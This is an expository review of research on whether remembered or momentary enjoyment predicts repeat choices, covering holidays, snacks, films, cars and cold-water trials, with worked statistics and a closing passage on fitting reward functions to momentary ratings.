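A gentler ending does not always affect memory separately from the peak. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, patients randomly assigned to a gentler ending did two minutes of easier exercise at the end of a standard exercise test. Among these 47 people, peak breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in remembered breathlessness, and also accounting for breathlessness at the end did not improve the prediction. The same was true of how breathless they expected to be in another test, the judgment most likely to affect whether someone agrees to one.

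*Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation* (2025) is the registry entry for a trial in which the Taiwanese group will measure actual attendance. It will test whether the gentler ending brings more women back for screening, with a focus on those who have rarely or never been screened. The sponsor, National Taiwan University Hospital, began the trial in March 2026 and plans to enrol 248 women at five sites and finish in December 2030. If about half of the women in the standard group return, the difference between groups would have to be about 18 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than three times the raw difference in the colonoscopy trial.

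## Holidays: remembered enjoyment and the wish to go again

Medical advice influences whether people return for a colonoscopy but rarely whether they repeat a holiday, so the wish to go on holiday again should depend more on how the experience felt. The main evidence is the spring-break study, in which Wirtz and colleagues compared how well students' forecasts, momentary ratings and memories predicted whether they wanted the same holiday again.

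### Six rounds of questions

The researchers paid 46 students to take part and analysed the answers of 41. They excluded two who had not answered everything, two whose handheld computers broke down, and one who forgot to take his to London. Of the 41, 34 travelled with friends.

| When | What the students reported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks before | Forecast of the break | E-mail |
| 2–4 days before | The same forecast again | On collecting the computer |
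| During the break | Momentary ratings, seven times a day | Handheld computer |
| 2–4 days after | Memory of the break | On returning the computer |
| 4 weeks after | Memory again | E-mail |
| 5 weeks after | Desire to repeat the break, from 1 to 7 | Laboratory |

In the first five rounds, the students answered the same 13 questions with only the tense changed. Ten asked how strongly they felt an emotion, such as joy or guilt, from 0 to 6. The other three were statements about the break as a whole, which they rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Wirtz and colleagues averaged the answers into three scores, one for pleasant emotion, one for unpleasant emotion and one for overall enjoyment.

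The statements about the whole break are partly retrospective. A student who agrees on Wednesday that "I am satisfied with this break" is judging everything since she left home. The emotion questions come closer to how she feels when the beep sounds. The researchers analysed the three scores separately and got the same main result each time, so that result does not depend on the statements about the whole break.

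### Why memories were stronger than the moments

The students both predicted and remembered stronger emotion, pleasant and unpleasant, than their momentary ratings averaged. The gaps were at least 0.6 standard deviations for pleasant emotion and overall enjoyment, and at least 0.5 for unpleasant emotion. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people who look forward or back think of the notable events and forget the neutral stretches. The peak-end rule could explain why memories exceed the average, since a peak is at least as extreme as the mean, but it cannot explain the forecasts, because the students made them two weeks before they left, when they had no peak to remember.

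Mitchell and colleagues found the same pattern among the Californian cyclists, people on a tour of Europe and students who went home for Thanksgiving. According to *Wish you were here?*, a review of holiday research by a psychology journalist (Jarrett, 2011), people in these groups generally enjoyed themselves at the time, but less than they had expected or later remembered. Their diaries recorded disappointments and minor distractions that they forgot soon after returning.

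Exaggerated memories do not by themselves change people's choices. If every student remembered the break as one point better than it was, the student who enjoyed it most would still remember it most fondly, and the correlation between remembered enjoyment and any other measure would stay the same. A uniform shift matters only when people compare a holiday with something they remember with less exaggeration, such as staying at home. Even then the effect is unclear. George Loewenstein told the Association for Psychological Science magazine that people who are away idealise home life too, and forget the chores and quarrels until they get back.

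### What a path analysis does

Some correlations between the students' forecasts and their desire to repeat the break were not statistically significant, which with 41 people means they were below about 0.31. Because remembered and momentary ratings were strongly related, Wirtz and colleagues used a path analysis to separate their contributions.

The analysis starts from an assumed order, in which forecasts ($P$) come before momentary ratings ($M$), then the remembered evaluation ($R$), then the desire to repeat ($C$). Each variable can depend on all the earlier ones, which gives three equations:

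$$\begin{aligned}
M &= aP + e_1\\
R &= bP + cM + e_2\\
C &= dP + \beta_M M + \beta_R R + e_3.
\end{aligned}$$

All variables are standardized, and the $e$ terms stand for everything the equations leave out. The researchers estimate the weights from the correlations. Each weight in the third equation measures a variable's direct link to desire, meaning the link that remains among students with the same values on the other variables.

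Leaving out forecasts makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Multiplying the third equation by $M$ and averaging over students gives the first line below, and multiplying by $R$ gives the second:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_{MC} &= \beta_M + r_{MR}\,\beta_R\\
r_{RC} &= r_{MR}\,\beta_M + \beta_R.
\end{aligned}$$

Solving the two equations gives the earlier formula for $\beta_M$. The first equation also splits the correlation between momentary ratings and desire into a direct part, $\beta_M$, and a part that runs through memory, $r_{MR}\beta_R$. With the earlier invented correlations (0.5 between momentary ratings and desire, and 0.7 for the other two pairs), the direct part is 0.02 and the part through memory is $0.7 \times 0.69 = 0.48$.

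Wirtz and colleagues found such a pattern, in which only memory had a direct link to desire. But a path analysis cannot confirm the causal order it assumes. With four variables and a link between every pair, the equations reproduce the six correlations exactly in any order, so an analysis in which the desire to go back shapes the memory would fit just as well. The researchers asked about desire a week after the last memory questions, but a student may have decided much earlier that she wanted to go back, and this could have influenced what she remembered.

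### What 41 students can show

How large a direct link the study could have missed depends on the standard error of the weights. For two predictors, the standard error of either weight is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mathcal R^2}{(n-3)(1-r_{MR}^2)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $\mathcal R^2$ is the share of the variation in desire that the two predictors explain together. The term $1-r_{MR}^2$ makes the error grow as the predictors become more alike, because fewer students then have a good memory of a poor week or the reverse, and only such students can separate the two. The table keeps the invented correlations of 0.5 between momentary ratings and desire and 0.7 between momentary ratings and memory, and changes only the correlation between memory and desire. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on each weight for 41 people.

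| Memory–desire correlation | Weight on momentary ratings | Weight on memory | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.69 | ±0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.49 | ±0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | ±0.39 |

In the middle row, momentary ratings have a real direct link to desire, about a third as strong as memory's. A study of 41 people would find that link statistically significant only about one time in eight, so memory would usually appear to be the only predictor. Detecting the link with 80% probability would take nearly 400 people. The spring-break result is therefore good evidence that memory predicts the desire to repeat a holiday, but weak evidence that momentary ratings add nothing.

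Both correlations with desire come from the same people, so comparing them requires a method that accounts for this, such as Williams's test. In the first row, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5 gives a $t$ of about 2.2, which is just significant. In the second row, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 gives a $t$ of 1.0, which could easily be due to chance.

### Similar questions and later information

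The same table shows how much the result could depend on the similarity between the memory questions and the question about desire. If this similarity added 0.1 to a true correlation of 0.6, the researchers would get the results in the first row when those in the second were correct. If it added 0.2 to a true correlation of 0.5, only memory would seem to matter when the two ratings mattered equally.

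Timing may also have favoured memory. The correlations with desire rose from forecasts to momentary ratings to memories, which is also the order in which the students gave them, and later answers can include later information. For example, a student who gave high ratings during the break might fall out with her travelling companion after returning home, then remember the break less fondly and not want to repeat it. Her memory would predict her desire better than her momentary ratings did because of something that happened after the break.

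The students also described their memories just two to four days after the break. Wirtz and colleagues report a similar pattern when they included these answers and the second set of forecasts. This helps a little, but a model that contains both sets of memories does not show whether the early ones alone would have predicted the desire to go again better than the momentary ratings. Testing the early memories alone would be better, because a month would separate them from the question about desire.

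### The reply about reliability

Random error in a predictor weakens its correlations, which is why Wirtz and colleagues count the greater reliability of the averaged momentary ratings as an advantage. The size of this advantage depends on how much a student's ratings vary from one beep to the next. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in single ratings comes from lasting differences between students, the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

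$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

An eight-day break has 56 beeps, so even if $\rho$ were only 0.2, the average would have a reliability of 0.93. The three statements about overall enjoyment had an average internal consistency of 0.88 across the five rounds. The two figures measure different kinds of reliability, but they suggest that memory was not at a great disadvantage.

A reliable average can also leave out part of the holiday. The computers beeped only during a 13-hour period, from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. for 19 students and from 11 a.m. to midnight for 16. The other six students started the period themselves when they woke up. For many students, the best and worst moments of spring break probably happen late at night. Their memories would include those hours, which the momentary ratings missed, so memories could better predict the wish to go again only because they cover more of the holiday.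 Averaging more ratings from the same hours would not fix this.

Wirtz and colleagues also used the mean rating, not the sum. They knew how long each break lasted, so they could have estimated the sum by multiplying each student's mean, measured from a neutral point, by the number of days. Until someone does this, the claim that, for holidays, remembered enjoyment is a better predictor than summed ratings rests on the finding that a holiday's length only weakly affects how people remember it.

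### Expectations as a cause of memory

Students who had forecast a better break tended to remember a better one, even among those with the same momentary ratings. Wirtz and colleagues take this as evidence that expectations shape memory directly. They cite Klaaren, Hodges and Wilson (1994), who found evidence that people reinterpret a past holiday to fit their expectations.

If expectations do affect memory, then raising them, as a travel brochure might, would also increase the desire to repeat a holiday without improving the holiday. If the direct weight of forecasts on memory, $b$, is 0.2 and memory's weight on desire is 0.69, then of two students with the same momentary ratings, one who had expected a break one standard deviation better would remember it as 0.2 standard deviations better, and her desire to repeat it would be about 0.14 standard deviations higher.

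The spring-break data cannot prove that expectations cause this. In the main path analysis, the forecasts and memories may agree partly because both came from e-mail questionnaires, while the momentary ratings came from a handheld computer. The forecasts may also carry information that the momentary ratings missed. A student who knows that she loves nightclubs will forecast a good break and remember one, even if the computer never asked her for a rating while she was dancing. Researchers could rule out both explanations by randomly giving people higher or lower expectations of the same trip.

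### Peaks, endings and the most memorable day

Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) tested the peak-end rule on holidays by surveying 49 people before the trip, every day during it and again afterwards. Jarrett reports that the length of the holiday made no difference to how happy people remembered being, but the peak-end rule did not predict their memories very accurately. The best predictor was how happy they had been during the most memorable or unusual 24 hours.

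This finding helps explain a case like Diener's morning in Cancun, which was unusual as well as unpleasant, but it is harder to use for prediction. A researcher can find the peak and the end in the momentary ratings as soon as the traveller gets home, but has to ask the traveller which day was the most memorable. Kemp's team expected the answer to change over time, and remembered happiness to change with it. A researcher who has to ask people what they remember to know which ratings matter could instead ask how happy they remember being.

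The end of a holiday is also less clear than the end of a cold-water trial. The tourism researcher Jeroen Nawijn interviewed hundreds of tourists in the Netherlands at different stages of their trips. Mood was high for most of the trip, fell between 80% and 90% of the way through, and recovered in the final tenth. The ending of an eight-day holiday would therefore look better if it were defined as the last day rather than the last two days. These are averages over different people, so individual trips may not follow the same pattern.

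The outcome in Kemp and colleagues' holiday study was remembered happiness, so the study does not show whether the most memorable day also determines where people go next.

### From the wish to the trip

Like the spring-break study, tourism research often measures the wish to go again instead of actual return trips. Its usual outcome is revisit intention, a traveller's stated inclination to come back. *From experience to intention* (2026), a study of rural tourism, calls it a good indicator of real revisits. If that is right, the spring-break result should carry over to bookings but be harder to detect there.

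Suppose the wish correlates 0.4 with an actual return trip, and memory and momentary ratings affect returning only through the wish. If they correlate with the wish at the invented values of 0.7 and 0.5, memory would correlate $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ with returning, and momentary ratings 0.20. A study would need about 680 travellers to have an 80% chance of telling these two correlations apart. Researchers would also have to follow the travellers for a long time, because most spring-break destinations attract first-time visitors, who may return years later or not at all.

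What travellers remember just after a trip may be a poor guide to what they remember when they book the next one. According to *Influence of memorability on revisit intention in welcome back tourism* (2022), most studies of tourists' memories question people who have just finished their trip, and few examine long-term memory. Even the four-week delay in the spring-break study is short compared with the year that many people leave between holidays.

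Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people who choose by memory often fail to choose the experiences they would enjoy most. But Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people may take holidays partly because they "will enjoy the anticipation and recollection for a longer time than the event itself". Someone who spends a miserable week cycling in the rain and then tells the story happily for ten years may be right to go again. Momentary ratings that stop when she returns home would leave out much of what she gets from the trip. So the students were not clearly mistaken to want to repeat a break they had enjoyed less than they remembered.

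### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would send each person on two weekend trips, in random order and at the researchers' expense, and have them rate both trips as they happened. Some weeks later, they would evaluate each trip separately, in a format unlike the later choice. They would then choose which trip to repeat, at the same price and for the same length as before, and the researchers would book it. A second group would give no momentary ratings, to check whether being prompted for ratings changed the memories or the choices.

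The informative travellers are those whose summed ratings favour one trip and whose memory favours the other. If memory correctly predicts the choice of two-thirds of them, the study needs about 70 such people for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. If only one traveller in five has such a conflict, the study needs about 350 travellers in total. Researchers could create more conflicts by adding a pleasant but dull final day to one trip, which would raise its sum and weaken its ending. However, travellers would know that this trip was longer, and many would choose it for the extra free day away. A second version of the choice should therefore offer both destinations for the same number of days. The sum from the original trips would then no longer be a sensible forecast, and the mean momentary rating would be a fairer comparison with memory.

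Even a study in which people chose between trips would not show that memory causes the choice. To show that, researchers would have to change people's memories after the holiday. A study by Braun-LaTour, Grinley and Elizabeth Loftus (2006) suggests that this is possible. They took 129 people who had been to Disneyland and showed half of them an advertisement featuring Bugs Bunny, followed by another visitor's account of meeting him. Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros. character, so he could not have been there. Jarrett reports that 36% of this half later said they had met him too, compared with 8.7% of the others. The reported results show a change in what people remembered, but not in how much they wanted to return.

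A holiday company could test more honestly whether remembered enjoyment affects rebooking. It could send a random half of its customers photographs of the best moments of their own trip and the other half general photographs of the same resort, so that both groups were equally reminded of the place. Because the company would choose the groups after the holiday, their trips would have been equally enjoyable on average. If 20% of customers normally book again, the company would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. It should also ask both groups how they remember the holiday, because if the photographs raised bookings without improving those memories, they would be working in some other way.

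## Food, films, exercise and work: when memory decides and when it does not

People may wait a year before repeating a holiday, but they often eat the same snack again within days. Food researchers can therefore watch what people do next instead of asking what they would like to do. They can also measure how soon a person wants the experience again, a question that hardly arises with cold water or a colonoscopy.

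### How soon people want the same food again

Each bite of a food is usually less enjoyable than the one before, an effect psychologists call sensory-specific satiety. A large portion therefore tends to end worse than a small one, although it has more bites to enjoy. Shiv, Morewedge and Garbinsky (2014) used this difference in *Interference of the End* to find out which part of a snack determines when people want it again.

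According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's the Last Bite That Keeps You Coming Back for More*, 134 students in one experiment ate either 3 or 15 crackers and rated their enjoyment of each one. The next day, they decided when they wanted to eat the crackers again, and those who had eaten 3 typically chose to receive a free box sooner than those who had eaten 15. Enjoyment of the last cracker statistically accounted for the difference. Summed momentary ratings favour the larger portion, because 15 crackers give more total enjoyment than 3 if the later ones are still pleasant.

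Some students had to recall either the start or the end of the previous day's snack before deciding. Those who recalled the end chose much as students without instructions did. Among those who recalled the start, portion size made no difference to the delay they chose. This suggests that people normally consult their memory of the end, but with six groups of about 22 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

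In a second experiment, everyone drank juice and then ate two crackers, which partly restored their taste for juice. Some then had one more sip. The next day, they wanted juice again sooner than the others did, even though they had drunk more of it. The table uses invented enjoyment ratings from 0 to 10 to compare the two experiments. Enjoyment of the crackers starts at 8 and falls by half a point with each cracker. The juice scores 8, 6 and 4 over three equal parts, and the later sip scores 5.

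| Score | 3 crackers | 15 crackers | Juice | Juice with a later sip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 22.5 | 67.5 | 18 | 23 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.75 |
| End | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

People came back sooner to the small portion of crackers and to the juice with an extra, later sip. Only the end rating predicts both results. The sum gets the crackers wrong and, with these numbers, the mean gets the juice wrong, though the mean would be right if the extra sip had scored above 6.

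The third experiment comes closest to changing the memory alone. Everyone drank eight ounces of grape juice. Some people rated each ounce on a separate page, some put all their ratings on one page, where they could see the earlier ones, and some gave no ratings. The one-page group remembered their initial enjoyment better, and the next day they wanted the juice again sooner than either of the other groups. Since everyone drank the same amount of the same juice, the summed ratings don't obviously explain the difference.

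A long delay before eating a food again does not necessarily mean that someone remembers it unfavorably. A person who eats 15 crackers every five days eats as many as a person who eats 3 a day, and may like them just as much. The delay also measures whether someone wants the food at a certain time, which is narrower than whether they prefer one experience to another. The juice experiments are harder to explain this way, because people who drank as much as the others, or more, came back sooner.

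Morewedge and colleagues also gave people who had eaten chocolate truffles a coupon for a free bag, valid for two weeks, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *How Well You Enjoy Your Last Bite of a Food*. Everyone collected the bag, but people who had eaten a larger portion took four days longer than people who had eaten one truffle. How satisfied people felt after the last truffle was the main predictor of the delay. Again, people returned more slowly after the larger portion, although it probably gave them more total enjoyment. However, they reported their satisfaction straight after eating, so this result shows that the end matters but doesn't test a later memory against the sum.

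*Does liking or wanting determine repeat consumption delay?* (2014), which reports the truffle study, also distinguishes liking a food from wanting more of it. In its first experiment, liking at the end of eating predicted how many days people wanted to wait before eating the food again, but wanting more did not. The distinction matters because people can stop wanting crackers just because they are full, and fullness passes within hours.

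These results are compatible with Mah and Bernstein's failure to find a peak-end effect for sweets, because their participants rated sweets without eating them, so satiety could not make the last ones less appealing. Endings also matter less in some kinds of exercise. In the breathlessness trial with a gentler ending, the end did not improve on the peak alone as a predictor of what patients expected next time. People may remember a hard effort followed by an easy one mainly for the hard part, whereas their enjoyment of the last of 15 crackers is a good indication of how much they would want a 16th.

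### Whether to watch the rest of a film

*Memory underpinnings of future intentions* (Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues, 2017) closely resembles the spring-break study but uses a film. In it, 120 students read a short plot description of *Caramel*, a Lebanese comedy-drama, said how much they expected to enjoy it, and then watched the first 28 minutes. Half rated the film's pleasantness every four minutes, and the other half rated it once, when the excerpt stopped.

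A week later, the students evaluated the film again, recalled as many scenes as they could, and rated how pleasant each had been. The outcome was their average answer to six questions about whether they intended to watch the rest of the film, its sequel, or another film by the same director or with the same actors, pay to see the whole film, and recommend it to a friend.

The students' remembered evaluation of the film explained 72% of the variation in their intentions (standardised weight 0.85). The average rating of the scenes they recalled added little (a weight of 0.10 when both were in the model). The rating from the first session predicted the remembered evaluation with a weight of 0.61, so its indirect effect on intentions was about $0.61 \times 0.85 = 0.52$. Its direct weight was 0.12, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.107). This weight and P value imply a 95% confidence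 interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.27, so the direct effect may be anywhere from zero to about a third as strong as the remembered evaluation's.

Stragà and colleagues' main momentary measure pooled the single rating from half of the students with the last of the repeated ratings from the other half. They got the same result when they averaged the repeated ratings instead. Everyone had watched for the same length of time, so this average ranks those students in the same order as a sum would. The film study therefore provides the comparison with the sum that the spring-break study lacks, although only for half of the students and for an experience of fixed length.

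The way the researchers measured memory also gave it some advantages. The students answered six questions for their remembered evaluation but only one, about pleasantness, at each point in the film. They gave the evaluation in the same session as their intentions, on similar 7-point scales, and recommending a film to a friend is close to saying that it was good. A second study, with 105 new students, removed one of these differences by asking all six questions straight after the film. Adding direct links from these answers to later intentions still did not significantly improve the model. But an overall rating given after a film is already a remembered evaluation, so this study compares a memory a few minutes old with one a week old.

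The second study also asked about films centred on one of the characters. Layale, the main character, appeared in 46% of the excerpt, while Lili and Jamale each appeared in about 15%. Students in an earlier test had liked Lili, an eccentric old woman, a lot, but not Jamale, a would-be actress. The table gives the weights for the 91 students who correctly remembered at least one scene with each character.

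| Character in the proposed film | Weight on overall evaluation | Weight on remembered scenes with that character |
|---|---|---|
| Layale | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Lili | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Jamale | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Students deciding whether to watch a film about Lili, a character in *Caramel*, relied mostly on her scenes, which they could recall easily. An overall evaluation of *Caramel* is not much help with that choice. They remembered only two of Jamale's scenes on average, which may be why they relied more on their overall evaluation when the film was about her. Stragà and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results for each character, so it needs a separate test.

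### Why memory is closest to the choice

Kahneman and colleagues argued that people deciding whether to repeat an experience have only their memory of it to go on. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that feelings leave little trace in memory. People can report their feelings while they last, and for a short time afterward can relive them fairly accurately by recalling the episode in detail. After that, they reconstruct how they must have felt from general knowledge about such experiences.

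Stragà and colleagues offer a reason why people often rely mostly on one overall evaluation. They draw on the idea that people form an evaluation during an experience and store it. Retrieving it later is quicker than recalling many scenes, evaluating each one and combining the results. People would be expected to make that effort only when the stored evaluation does not answer the question, as with the film about Lili.

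Let $H$ be everything a person retains from an experience when she decides, including an overall evaluation, some scenes and a few facts, such as the price. Her feelings at the time can influence the choice $C$ only through $H$. The remembered evaluation $R$ is one number that she reports from $H$, so it will usually be more closely related to $C$ than the momentary ratings $M$ are. But $R$ can leave out part of $H$ that affects the choice. If $M$ contains information about that part, it still helps predict $C$ once $R$ is known. For example, ratings given during Lili's scenes might predict interest in a film about her better than an overall evaluation of *Caramel* does.

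If choices depend on $H$, then changing what someone recalls should change the choice even when the experience stays the same. The experiments with crackers and grape juice support this. In *Recall of Vegetable Eating Affects Future Predicted Enjoyment and Choice of Vegetables*, the psychologists Robinson, Blissett and Higgs asked British students to remember eating vegetables, which affected how much they expected to enjoy vegetables and whether they chose them. The same team reports in *Changing memory of food enjoyment to increase food liking, choice and intake* (2012) that people who, immediately after eating a food, rehearsed what they had enjoyed about it remembered it as more enjoyable, a change that ratings given during the meal could not include.

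Memories also change without any such prompting. In *Memorable meals*, people rated their happiness while eating over eight days, and the ratings averaged 80.4. Their remembered happiness averaged 75.4 immediately after the eight days and 79.3 four weeks later. This differs from the rosy view of holidays, since memory first fell below the momentary ratings and then nearly returned to them. Such changes are a reason to collect the remembered evaluation close to the time of the choice.

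### Forecasts, memories and poor choices

Schwarz and Xu propose that people draw on the same general beliefs when they predict an experience, choose it and later remember it. Memory can therefore match both prediction and choice, whatever the experience was like. For example, someone who buys a luxury car because they expect to love it answers from that same belief when asked how driving it usually feels.

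They illustrate this with driving. Students predicted how intensely they would feel ten positive emotions, such as happiness, in each of three cars. Drivers of many cars reported how they usually felt in their own car, or how they had felt on one recent trip, which for University of Michigan staff was that day's commute. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 6. The drivers' figures are estimates for a car with the same market value as each model.

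| Report | BMW | Honda Accord | Ford Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 4.53 | 3.10 | 1.91 |
| Usual feelings, university staff | 4.99 | 4.21 | 3.38 |
| Usual feelings, web survey | 4.88 | 4.19 | 3.50 |
| Latest commute, university staff | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Latest trip of 20 minutes or more, web survey | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.42 |
| Latest drive just for fun, web survey | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.97 |

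Drivers of more valuable cars said they usually felt better at the wheel, as the students had predicted. But the car's value made no significant difference to how they felt on a specific commute or trip, except when they had driven for fun, probably because they were then paying attention to the car. On other trips, drivers think about work, traffic or the children in the back seat. A test drive is misleading because the buyer pays attention to the car throughout.

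The driving study has weaknesses as a test of memory against experience. Nobody gave ratings while driving, so the reports of specific trips are also memories, though recent ones. Drivers asked about their usual feelings had just named their car, while those asked about a trip named it afterwards, so the order of the questions may explain part of the difference. The study shows how a forecast and a general memory can agree with each other while both differ from a typical trip. But Schwarz and Xu didn't measure whether anybody bought the same kind of car again, so the study doesn't show which of these determines the next purchase.

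Shared beliefs could also mislead a researcher who looks only at momentary ratings, memories and choices. Suppose that a prior belief $K$ and the momentary ratings $M$ are unrelated, and that

$$R = 0.6K + 0.5M + e_1, \qquad C = 0.6K + e_2,$$

with every variable on a standard scale. In this invented case, neither the experience nor the memory has any influence on the choice. Yet memory correlates $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with choice, and momentary ratings correlate 0 with it. Using the earlier formula, the weight on memory is $0.36/(1-0.25) = 0.48$ and the weight on momentary ratings is −0.24. The researcher would conclude that people choose by memory. Adding an accurate measure of $K$ to the equation would reduce both weights to zero.

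This is a good reason to ask people for forecasts, as both the spring-break and film studies did. In the first film study, a direct link from forecasts to intentions had a weight of only 0.10 and did not significantly improve the model. Prior beliefs were probably weak there, because Stragà and colleagues deliberately chose a little-known film, *Caramel*. Most people have firm beliefs about BMWs before they drive one, so beliefs that influence both memory and choice could explain much more of the agreement between the two for cars than for *Caramel*.

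People can also remember an experience correctly and still fail to learn from it. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, found that people misremember their forecasts. Before the 2005 Super Bowl, 19 Philadelphia Eagles fans predicted how happy they would be in general five days after a defeat, averaging 3.95 on a 7-point scale. After the Eagles lost, the fans rated their happiness at 4.89 but remembered having predicted 4.47. Before the 2008 presidential election, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how they would feel about an Obama victory, averaging 1.89 on a 9-point scale. A week after Obama won, they rated their feelings at 2.73 but remembered having predicted 2.44. In both cases, the error they remembered was less than half the actual error.

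According to Schwarz and Xu, people's memory of an experience moves towards what they expected, whereas in Meyvis and colleagues' studies, people's memory of their forecast moves towards what they felt. Either change hides the forecasting mistake. If memory of the experience has moved towards the forecast, a remembered evaluation will agree with the next choice. But if people remember the experience accurately and keep forecasting as before, their next choice may follow the forecast and contradict the memory.

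Meyvis and colleagues describe an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner in which people enjoyed a jellybean equally whether they had just eaten a better or worse flavour. They remembered this correctly, but still expected such contrasts to affect their enjoyment of ice cream and songs. In a study with sweets, Meyvis and colleagues found that people learned more from their forecasting errors when they were reminded of their original forecasts.

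### Stopping or continuing

A person in the middle of an experience doesn't need to remember how it feels. Someone eating crackers can decide whether to take another from how the last one tasted. In the invented ratings above, a person who has eaten 15 crackers has a higher sum than one who has eaten 3, but has far less reason to continue. The sum counts past enjoyment, which stopping doesn't change. The current momentary rating is more relevant because it indicates what the next cracker will be like, which the person can compare with whatever else they could be doing.

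Research on eating broadly supports this. Shiv and colleagues cite several studies in which sensory-specific satiety is a major influence on how much people eat at a sitting. In *Desire over Time*, Redden describes desire as depending on how much a person has consumed, how varied it was and how long ago. On this account, past consumption affects the next choice directly, so two people with equally fond memories of a food can want it to different degrees.

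Both present feeling and portion size influence when people stop eating. Shiv and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to finish the portion in front of them, whether it is small or large, so the size of a bowl can predict when someone stops better than any rating does.

### When people can see or compare durations

Memory also predicts choice less well when people know how long each option will last. Remembered evaluations often leave out duration, but someone choosing between a 10-minute and a two-hour dental procedure will consider it. In Ariely and Loewenstein's experiments with annoying sounds, duration had much more effect when people named a price or chose between each sound and a standard one than when they rated each sound on its own.

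One explanation is that some features are hard to judge in isolation. Ariely and Loewenstein describe a study by the psychologist Christopher Hsee in which people said how much salary they would offer job candidates. One candidate had better university grades, and the other had more experience with the programming language the job required. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced programmer. People who saw only one offered more to the candidate with better grades, presumably because they had little idea how much programming experience was a lot. Similarly, people may be able to tell that 20 seconds of unpleasant noise is long only if they have another noise to compare it with.

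Even when people chose between sounds, duration mattered mainly if a sound was about as annoying as the standard. Making a very loud sound a few seconds longer rarely changed anybody's decision, since people already preferred the standard. Similarly, a traveller who hated one airline and liked another will not be swayed by an extra 20 minutes in the air, but a traveller who remembers both flights as equally dull may decide on flight time alone.

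The summed momentary rating does not solve this problem, because it includes the length of the past experience, and the next one may be longer or shorter. A better forecast would combine the memory of a typical minute with the stated length of the new option, as Ariely and Loewenstein advise people to do when choosing. Researchers would have to estimate from data how much weight to give length.

Drawing attention to duration has a similar effect. Ariely and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Rinot and Zakay in which people judged how annoying sounds were. Their judgments depended more on a sound's length when they also had to estimate how long it had lasted. Asking for both judgments in one questionnaire may therefore change the remembered evaluation that the researcher is trying to measure.

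### Repetition, habit and distraction

For something that people do every day, the last occasion is only one of many. Suppose that expected liking is a simple average of all past episodes. If $V_n$ is the average after $n$ episodes and $R$ is the remembered evaluation of the next one, the new average is

$$V_{n+1} = V_n + \frac{R - V_n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose people expect a dish to be as good as the average of the times they have eaten it. Someone who remembers their only previous meal as an 8 and then has a bad one that scores 2 will now expect a 5. Someone with 99 earlier meals that average 8 will expect 7.94 after the same bad meal. A remembered evaluation of the latest meal would therefore predict the first person's next order much better than the second's. People probably give recent meals more weight than a simple average does. In *The influence of recent tasting experience on expected liking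 for foods* (2013), Robinson, Blissett and Higgs found that one disappointing tasting lowered expected liking a day later, even though earlier evidence had suggested that such expectations are fairly stable.

How much people enjoy repeating something depends on how often they do it. *Is variety the spice of life?* gives the example of a favourite food, which would quickly become tiresome as the starter, main course and dessert of one meal but would be welcome three times over a month. The memory of the food could be equally good in both cases. When people plan ahead, they underestimate how much they will like repeating something at long intervals, partly because they imagine the intervals as shorter than they are. A person choosing snacks for the coming weeks may therefore pick more variety than her memory of each snack would suggest.

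Decisions at work often come in rapid succession too, as they did in laboratory experiments by Herrnstein and colleagues, which Ariely and Loewenstein describe. People earned coins by choosing repeatedly between two buttons. One button always paid more at that moment, but using it reduced total earnings, either by lowering the value of later coins or by lengthening the wait for them. People were much more likely to keep pressing that button when it lengthened the wait. Their choices then followed the immediate reward more than the total, even though the total was money and easy to add up.

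Habit is the extreme case, because a person acting out of habit may not consult any evaluation. A commuter who drives every morning could probably say clearly how driving feels, without having used that judgment to decide how to travel. Finishing whatever is on the plate may be a similar habit. In an established routine, the simplest forecast is that people will do what they did last time. A remembered evaluation is more likely to matter when something interrupts the routine, such as a new job or a closed road.

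Distraction during an experience can weaken the influence of memory on later choices. In one of Morewedge and colleagues' experiments, people's enjoyment of a food had less influence on whether they wanted it again if something had distracted them while they ate, perhaps because they remembered the enjoyment less strongly. This would also apply to the many meals people eat in front of a television, and to the commuters who were thinking about something other than the car.

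## What a reward learner infers from each signal

An agent acts one step at a time, so a reward learner has to assign a reward to every step. Momentary ratings already give a number for each step. A choice between two experiences compares them as wholes, so the learner has to infer how much each step contributed. The usual method assumes that people choose as if they added up how good or bad each moment was, but most students in the cold-water experiment did not choose that way.

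### Fitting a reward to momentary ratings

Suppose that a person watches an agent and rates it at every step. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the agent's action and $f_t$ for the rating. The learner searches for a function $\hat r$, usually a neural network, that makes the total squared error

$$\sum_t \big(f_t-\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

as small as possible. The agent then practises. After each step it receives $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the return. Since the return adds up estimated ratings, it is an estimate of the summed momentary rating.

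In the cold-water trials, the reward would be the negative of the discomfort rating, so the extra 30 seconds would lower the long trial's return by about 210. An agent maximizing this reward would end the trial as early as it could. Predictions based on the same reward would always favour the short trial, which 10 of the 32 students chose.

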